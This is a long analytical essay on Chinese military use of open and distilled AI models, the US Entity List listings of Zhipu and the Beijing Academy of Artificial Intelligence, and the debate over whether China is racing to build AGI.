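The press coverage does not make clear how the committees traced the visitors. IANS does not explain it, and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) does not mention the visits, though it reports that the chairmen drew on classified briefings. The report has a public annex on Zhipu and a separate classified one, so the strongest evidence may be secret.

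The strength of the finding depends on the method used. Location data could show that a mobile phone that is at the bureau most days was also at Zhipu's building. It would not show whom the owner met, and it might not show which company the owner visited if several share the building. An informant or an intercepted message could reveal the purpose of the visit, but outsiders would have to trust the committees' account.

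According to IANS, the committees do not say what the visitors discussed. They could have come to buy a system, ask for technical help, recruit staff or check the company's security. The visits are still more suggestive than a tender, because anyone can download Zhipu's open models and a unit that wanted only the public version did not need to go to the office.

The bureau also had a professional reason to be interested. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work released by then. A contract, a joint project or an early version of a model on a military network would be evidence that models were supplied to the military through the suspected channel.

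Seyfferth (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, writes that four of Zhipu's founders worked on an AI project that was partly funded by an institute with close ties to Chinese intelligence, according to the British security service MI5. The funding went to a particular project, and it would support the claim that Zhipu was built for state ends only if that project led to the company and the institute influenced the decision to found it.

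### Training on the outputs of American models

Military researchers also write about their own experiments. At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which AsiaOne reprinted as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked those and found about two dozen more cases.

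The review concerns distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher rates a photograph as 70% likely to show a frigate, 25% a destroyer and 5% a ferry. A student trained on all three numbers learns which ships look alike, which it could not learn from the label "frigate" alone. ChatGPT normally gives users only text, so a student learning from it has to imitate written answers instead. The student is usually weaker than the teacher in general but can be good at one task, and it is small enough to run on a drone or an isolated network.

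In the clearest military case, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to do the same work inside military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, but the researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Both can be true if the code they sent to OpenAI was less secret than the code the Chinese model would later handle.

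Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that classifies social media posts. The program was for monitoring and content moderation, so this is evidence about censorship rather than weapons.

Two other cases are closer to combat but have a weaker link to American models. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and choose targets after losing contact with their operators. The Academy of Military Science used it similarly for target recognition in simulated naval operations. Reuters names no American teacher model in either case, and distillation is a standard way to compress any model, including one's own.

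Reuters does not report how many of the documents involved an American teacher model, so the figure of 80 should not be read as a count of military systems trained on American models. The two American models Reuters names were far from the best available. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family.

Cheung argues that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to teach than correct answers. If so, they are benefiting cheaply from expensive research. Code summaries and labelled social media posts are poor examples of this practice because producing them takes little reasoning.

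Anthropic replied that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. It added that distilled models may lose the original model's safeguards. OpenAI, the PLA and the Chinese foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters. China has rejected American accusations about distillation, calling them AI "hegemonism" and arguing that American companies do the same.

### The Llama model of 2024

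The first such case to attract wide attention used an American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version, training it further on examples of the work they wanted it to do. They intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer military questions.

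Cheung considered it the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically studying how to use open models, especially Meta's. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, pointed out that the team had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of words in a large model's training data. The comparison is slightly unfair, because fine-tuning often takes far fewer than 100,000 examples. But it does suggest that ChatBIT's general ability came almost entirely from Llama, whose smaller early versions were already out of date.

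The researchers reported that ChatBIT did better than some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put the model into service. Reuters could not confirm its abilities. The research is official in the sense that the PLA paid the researchers' salaries, but no order to adopt the chatbot has come to light.

Meta's case shows why military use of a model, knowing supply by its developer and the developer's purpose should be treated as separate questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. PLA researchers had used its model, but Meta had not knowingly supplied them, and no one suggested that the company was built to serve China. A Chinese developer whose open model appears in a PLA paper should be assessed in the same way, though Chinese law gives the authorities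 much more power to demand its help.

Chinese models have since largely replaced Llama in the tenders, but some still build on American work. The "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory named in May 2025 is probably a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List

In January 2025, well before the House committees reported the visits, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. As with the military medical institutes in 2021, the department did not publicly identify a contract, product or military customer.

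Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. It added that the listing would not seriously affect its business, because it already controlled the core technology of its models.

In March 2025, the department also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in a group with computer makers and other bodies that it accused of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to the Chinese military. The academy said it was shocked that a non-profit research institute had been listed, said the decision had no factual basis and asked the department to withdraw it. Chinese officials condemned the listings as an abuse of export controls, as they had in 2021.

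Outside analysts can only partly judge who is right. The October 2024 notice requesting Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network predates the listing and is consistent with it. But the notice does not establish that Zhipu sold the models, and a request for an office chatbot is far from proof that the company was helping to modernise an army. The visits and the founders' project strengthen the case, though both became public more than a year and a half after the decision. The department may have had better evidence at the time.

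Public evidence of military links is weaker for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its known state support is civilian. Its models do not appear in any of the tenders in the table, and McFaul and colleagues do not include it among the suppliers they discuss. Military engineers could use much of its work because it is open to anyone, but they could use Llama for the same reason.

The listings may also achieve little. Putting a company on the Entity List makes it hard to export American chips to that company, but does not stop the PLA from downloading its models. Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips, and it released its most capable cyber model about 20 months after the department listed it. McFaul and Bresnick still think limiting American chips is worthwhile because it slows the commercial laboratories whose models the PLA adopts. They concede that public tenders cannot show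 how widely the PLA uses the models or the chips.

McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the PLA's newer AI suppliers are not under American sanctions. They recommend a more evidence-based approach that would restrict harmful suppliers and let harmless cooperation continue. On the public evidence, iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, is a clearer case of military supply than either Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

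## The dispute over a race to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI the top recommendation of its annual report. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that covers AI, proposes that the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The government would also give the project a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to put its orders ahead of almost all others.

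On the day of publication, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells AI software to the military.

Helberg's sentence could mean that China's leaders intend to reach AGI first, that Chinese companies intend to, or that one of them might succeed. People in the debate often support one of these claims with evidence about another.

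### The commission's evidence

The chapter gives plenty of evidence that China's government wants to lead in AI. It describes the 2017 AI plan, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and a target to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that Chinese commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" after a Google program beat China's best Go player in 2017. But a government could have adopted these policies for economic growth, military power or independence from American suppliers, without having AGI in mind.

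Some of the chapter's evidence even suggests the opposite. Before a company can release a chatbot, it has to test the model with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare at least 5,000 more that the model will refuse to answer. The commission thought such rules might hold Chinese AI back.

The Skeptic, one of the two voices in ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025, cites the same rules as evidence that China is not racing. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the public. However, licensing delays a product's release, not the research behind it, since a company can keep training its next model while it waits. The delays show that the Party values control over quick deployment, but they are weak evidence of whether China is racing to build AGI.

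### Lovely's criticism and the commissioners' replies

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the report in detail the day it came out, in the Obsolete article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that the United States build it. The report therefore gave no evidence for Helberg's claim.

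Lovely also listed technical errors. The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and says that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text", which makes no sense. Its definition of AGI contradicts itself, because it covers systems "as good as" people but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress could not use that definition to tell when the project had succeeded.

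These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the text, which is worrying in a proposal of this size, but they have no bearing on China's intentions. Lovely also made a mistake in saying that the whole report has 344 endnotes, when the first 28 pages of this chapter alone have more than 200.

Lovely's own evidence about China is fairly thin. The 2017 plan's target for the size of the AI industry in 2030 is close to ordinary market forecasts, which suggests normal industrial growth, but it was set five years before ChatGPT and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in late 2024. In a later online comment, under the username garrison, Lovely called the commission's failure to find evidence "pretty convincing evidence in itself". That would be true if the commission had looked hard for signs of an AGI programme, but it may not have looked at all, since its pages on AI are about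 chips, cloud computing and chatbots.

Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Two other commissioners defended the recommendation to Axios (2025), though not in reply to Lovely. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it, said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He warned against waiting for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in May 2025 he said he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so.

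This is an argument for taking precautions, and it does not depend on proof that China is racing. But it cannot support Helberg's claim, because if China's best work is always hidden, the public record, strong or weak, cannot count as evidence.

Whether the programme is worthwhile as insurance also depends on its cost. Kuiken estimated this at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, less than 5% of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so extra money would have been a small part of what the government could add. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair at the time, emphasised changes to how the government buys technology.

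The programme might also provoke the race it was meant to win. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* summarises a March 2025 paper by Schmidt, a former head of Google, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They argued that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could lead China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack. Two months earlier, Wang had bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war", so someone can want America to win and still oppose the project.

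Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whose comment Lovely appended to the article, asked what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two, since other countries would by then know that AGI was possible and would start their own programmes. Kuiken dismissed fears of starting an arms race because he thought one was already under way.

The commission's emphasis has since changed. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of the commission's policy analysts, distinguishes AGI from China's "general AI", which it says is aimed at goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. The paper takes this reading from CSET's 2022 report, whose authors later abandoned that view. CSET's China team and the commission have moved in opposite directions. In August 2026 Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha.

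### What China's leaders intend

Apart from the wording of plans, the best evidence that the leadership wants AGI is the attention and money it gave AI companies in early 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping within weeks of the release of the company's R1 model. In January the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. Representatives of the main economic ministries attended the launch of the funding plan, and Zhipu's chief executive was one of the co-chairs. The bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security.

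ChinaTalk's Skeptic thinks both events are less significant than they seem. The best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD. Liang reportedly discussed the coming Government Work Report with Li, but in the final text the government promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones, not AGI. The bank's programme also covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft. Much of the money will come as loans, bonds and leases, which are better suited to companies with products to sell than to laboratories doing speculative research.

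The distribution of computing power is better evidence of whether a state is trying to build AGI than a symbolic gesture such as a handshake. Training the largest language models requires huge numbers of chips in one place, so a state that wanted to build AGI this way would have to concentrate them. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for about ten clusters of 100,000, the size American companies were building. But the chips were scattered across small centres, many of them underused. In spring 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported that the Chinese government had still made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

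According to USCC, the Chinese government is pooling computing power by linking data centres into a national network. It had put about $6.2 billion into the wider building programme by June 2024, with more than $28 billion coming from other sources. But the new centres are spread over several western provinces where electricity is cheap, and the network is meant to serve many kinds of user. That makes it poorly suited to training one enormous model, though it is sensible infrastructure for an economy that uses a lot of AI.

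Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. In the published testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he says they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. His claim that they are not pursuing AGI is slightly too categorical, since the latest five-year plan does call for exploring paths to general AI. Chan says China's "Manhattan Project-like program" is for semiconductors. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers with government support, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls.

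China's chip programme is a national emergency effort, and outsiders can see much of it. No comparable effort for AGI has come to light. ChinaTalk's Believer could fairly reply that an AGI programme would need advanced chips first. But China would want the chips anyway for its economy and armed forces, so the chip programme doesn't settle whether China is racing to build AGI.

Others argue more broadly that China's leadership sees AI mainly as an economic tool. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (September 2025) called the race story "powerful, yet misleading" and contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from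 now. That attitude explains the emphasis on using AI in factories and hospitals, and it would also lead the Party to back AGI quickly if officials came to think AGI was five years away.

Official statements sound restrained. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the Chinese and American heads of state agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. Both are welcome but weak evidence of intent, because leaders have good reason to sound responsible in public, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons while they negotiated over them.

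### What the companies intend

The founders of several Chinese AI companies say openly that they want AGI. Liang has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the company was researching superintelligence and how to keep it aligned with human aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gave a commercial reason in early 2025, saying that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

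Company founders also have reasons to exaggerate, as Zhu Songchun of BIGAI has complained. Liang had less reason than most in early 2025 because DeepSeek had no outside investors, although an exciting promise may have helped him recruit. Not every company agreed with him. Baidu's Robin Li said the best AI was far from AGI and nobody knew how to reach it, and the start-up 01.AI had pulled back from building its own large models.

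The evidence that China is racing is therefore strongest for the companies' aims, but it does not show that the state shares those aims. Lovely makes the same distinction, saying that one can deny that China as a country is racing toward AGI without denying that its companies closely follow American companies that are trying to build it.

Chan thinks the industry as a whole is running several other races: to make models more efficient, to get people to use them, and to put AI into machines. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee are much more hostile to Beijing, but in their joint report of November 2026 they also describe the race for users, which a country could win without building AGI. The committees found that China gives away open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and compared this to the spread of Huawei's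 telephone equipment.

Work on efficiency is harder to separate from work on AGI. Chinese companies use designs that activate only part of a model for each word, and they store the model's numbers with less precision. Both techniques save computing power, which a company short of chips could use to offer a cheaper chatbot or build a more capable model. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency largely to necessity.

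### Money, chips and models since early 2025

ChinaTalk warned that its debate was a snapshot. Most of its figures now have later counterparts, mainly from Luong, Chan and Transformer:

| Measure | Figure in the early 2025 debate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending by big American technology companies | $206 billion by three companies in 2024 | $650 billion planned by four companies for 2026 |
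| Yearly spending by Chinese cloud companies | $17.5 billion planned by Alibaba | Under $40 billion by five companies in 2025, with no growth expected in 2026 |
| AI chips | More than 1 million added in China in 2024 | 1.25 million planned by Huawei and Cambricon for 2026 |
| Money raised by Zhipu | $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent | About $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing |
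| Chinese share of China's AI chip market | Not given | Nearly 41% in 2025 |

The spending gap has grown. In 2025 the four American companies spent at least $350 billion, nearly nine times the Chinese figure. If Chinese spending stayed flat as forecast, the ratio for 2026 would be more than 16 to 1. Luong notes that Bank of America put Chinese spending in 2025 much higher, at $98 billion, which would make that year's ratio about 3.6 to 1. On either estimate, nobody in China is betting on large-scale training as heavily as the American companies are, so the Skeptic's argument from spending is at least as strong as it was.

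The spending gap reflects what Chinese companies are able to spend as well as how much they want AGI. Export controls prevent them from buying the best chips, and investors have less capital to offer. A company that badly wanted AGI might therefore still spend little.

The results have also been better than the spending would suggest. Luong compares the largest training runs of 2025 on public data:

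5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.5 × 10²⁵ ≈ 33

The American company xAI used more computation to train Grok 4 than Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. But in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one combined index of tests, an unusually close result, at a quarter of the price. In April Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier, and in November the House committees described their performance as near-frontier.

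This weakens any argument that Chinese companies spend too little to be serious competitors. It does not affect the Skeptic's case about intentions, because ChinaTalk chose not to address what China might be able to achieve.

The House committees say that much of the Chinese companies' apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Chan agrees that this happens but thinks it does not fully explain how the companies stay so close, because Chinese researchers also publish real innovations. He also cites smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. These explanations matter to the idea of a race because, to the extent that a company learns from a rival's model, it needs the rival to stay ahead. Extraction can therefore help a company keep up but is of little use for finishing first.

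China may plan to follow the United States to AGI. Gwern cites Steve Hsu, a physicist and long-time believer in China's technological rise, who met investors, officials and researchers there in 2024. Hsu reported a "quiet confidence" that China could let the Americans take the risks, catch up a few years later and make most of the money. He found no one willing to spend a billion dollars on a single training run without clear approval from the top. This is one visitor's impression, but it fits the later figures on spending and model quality well. If Hsu is right, China's leaders could also change course quickly once someone else had shown that AGI was possible.

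The newer chip figures make the Believer's main explanation easier to test. In early 2025 the Believer said that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. Chinese chips are still weaker than Nvidia's, and companies will need many of them to run existing models for customers. But 1.25 million chips would fill 12 clusters of 100,000. If production keeps rising and the chips stay scattered, a shortage will become a weaker explanation for the lack of giant clusters.

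### A route that needs less computing power

All these comparisons assume that AGI will come from training ever larger language models. The studies by Hannas and colleagues at CSET suggest that if China reaches AGI through brain-inspired or embodied AI, which may need far less computing power, analysts who count chips and data centres could miss it. Kuiken told The Washington Times (2025) that engineers whom export controls cut off from the best chips will look for "alternative pathways and novel solutions".

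The reply is logically sound, and a small laboratory might find something important. But even a cheap approach needs people and experiments, which should leave some traces, and the known ones are modest. Total investment in Chinese brain-inspired AI is less than 1% of Alibaba's three-year spending plan, and CASIA's SpikingBrain models started from Alibaba's language models. If the leadership believed China would win this way, it would probably have spent more on it.

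If those who make this argument treat heavy spending as a sign that China is racing, and light spending as a sign that it is racing efficiently, then they cannot use spending as evidence of a race. They would need other evidence to support their case.

### Who promoted the idea of a race

Transformer traces the story of a race with China to people who stood to gain from it. In 2017, while seeking billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

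Transformer names CSET among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and reports that several officials behind the 2022 chip controls had overlapped at CSET and at the White House science office. It adds that CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, and discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder.

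China could be racing to build AGI even if every American who says so has a financial motive. But the history of the claim is a reason to check whether there is independent evidence for it, which Altman's 2017 version apparently lacked. Companies have also cited competition with China in support of opposite policies, with Anthropic arguing for tighter chip controls and Nvidia arguing against them.

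### What would change each side's mind

ChinaTalk states most clearly what would make it reconsider its position, namely the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources" and also changing their tone in public. Transformer treats centralised computing power as a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort, so it would presumably have to reconsider too. For Hsu, the sign would be open approval from the top leadership for a training run costing a billion dollars or more. Lovely never ruled out a Chinese race to AGI and asked only for solid evidence of one.

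Plentiful chips without giant clusters would count against the Believer's position. The commissioners named no observation that would change their minds, and few observations could if, as Kuiken assumes, the best work is always hidden. Signs of CSET's alternative route would be state spending that commercial demand cannot explain and general abilities that a system did not get from a language model.
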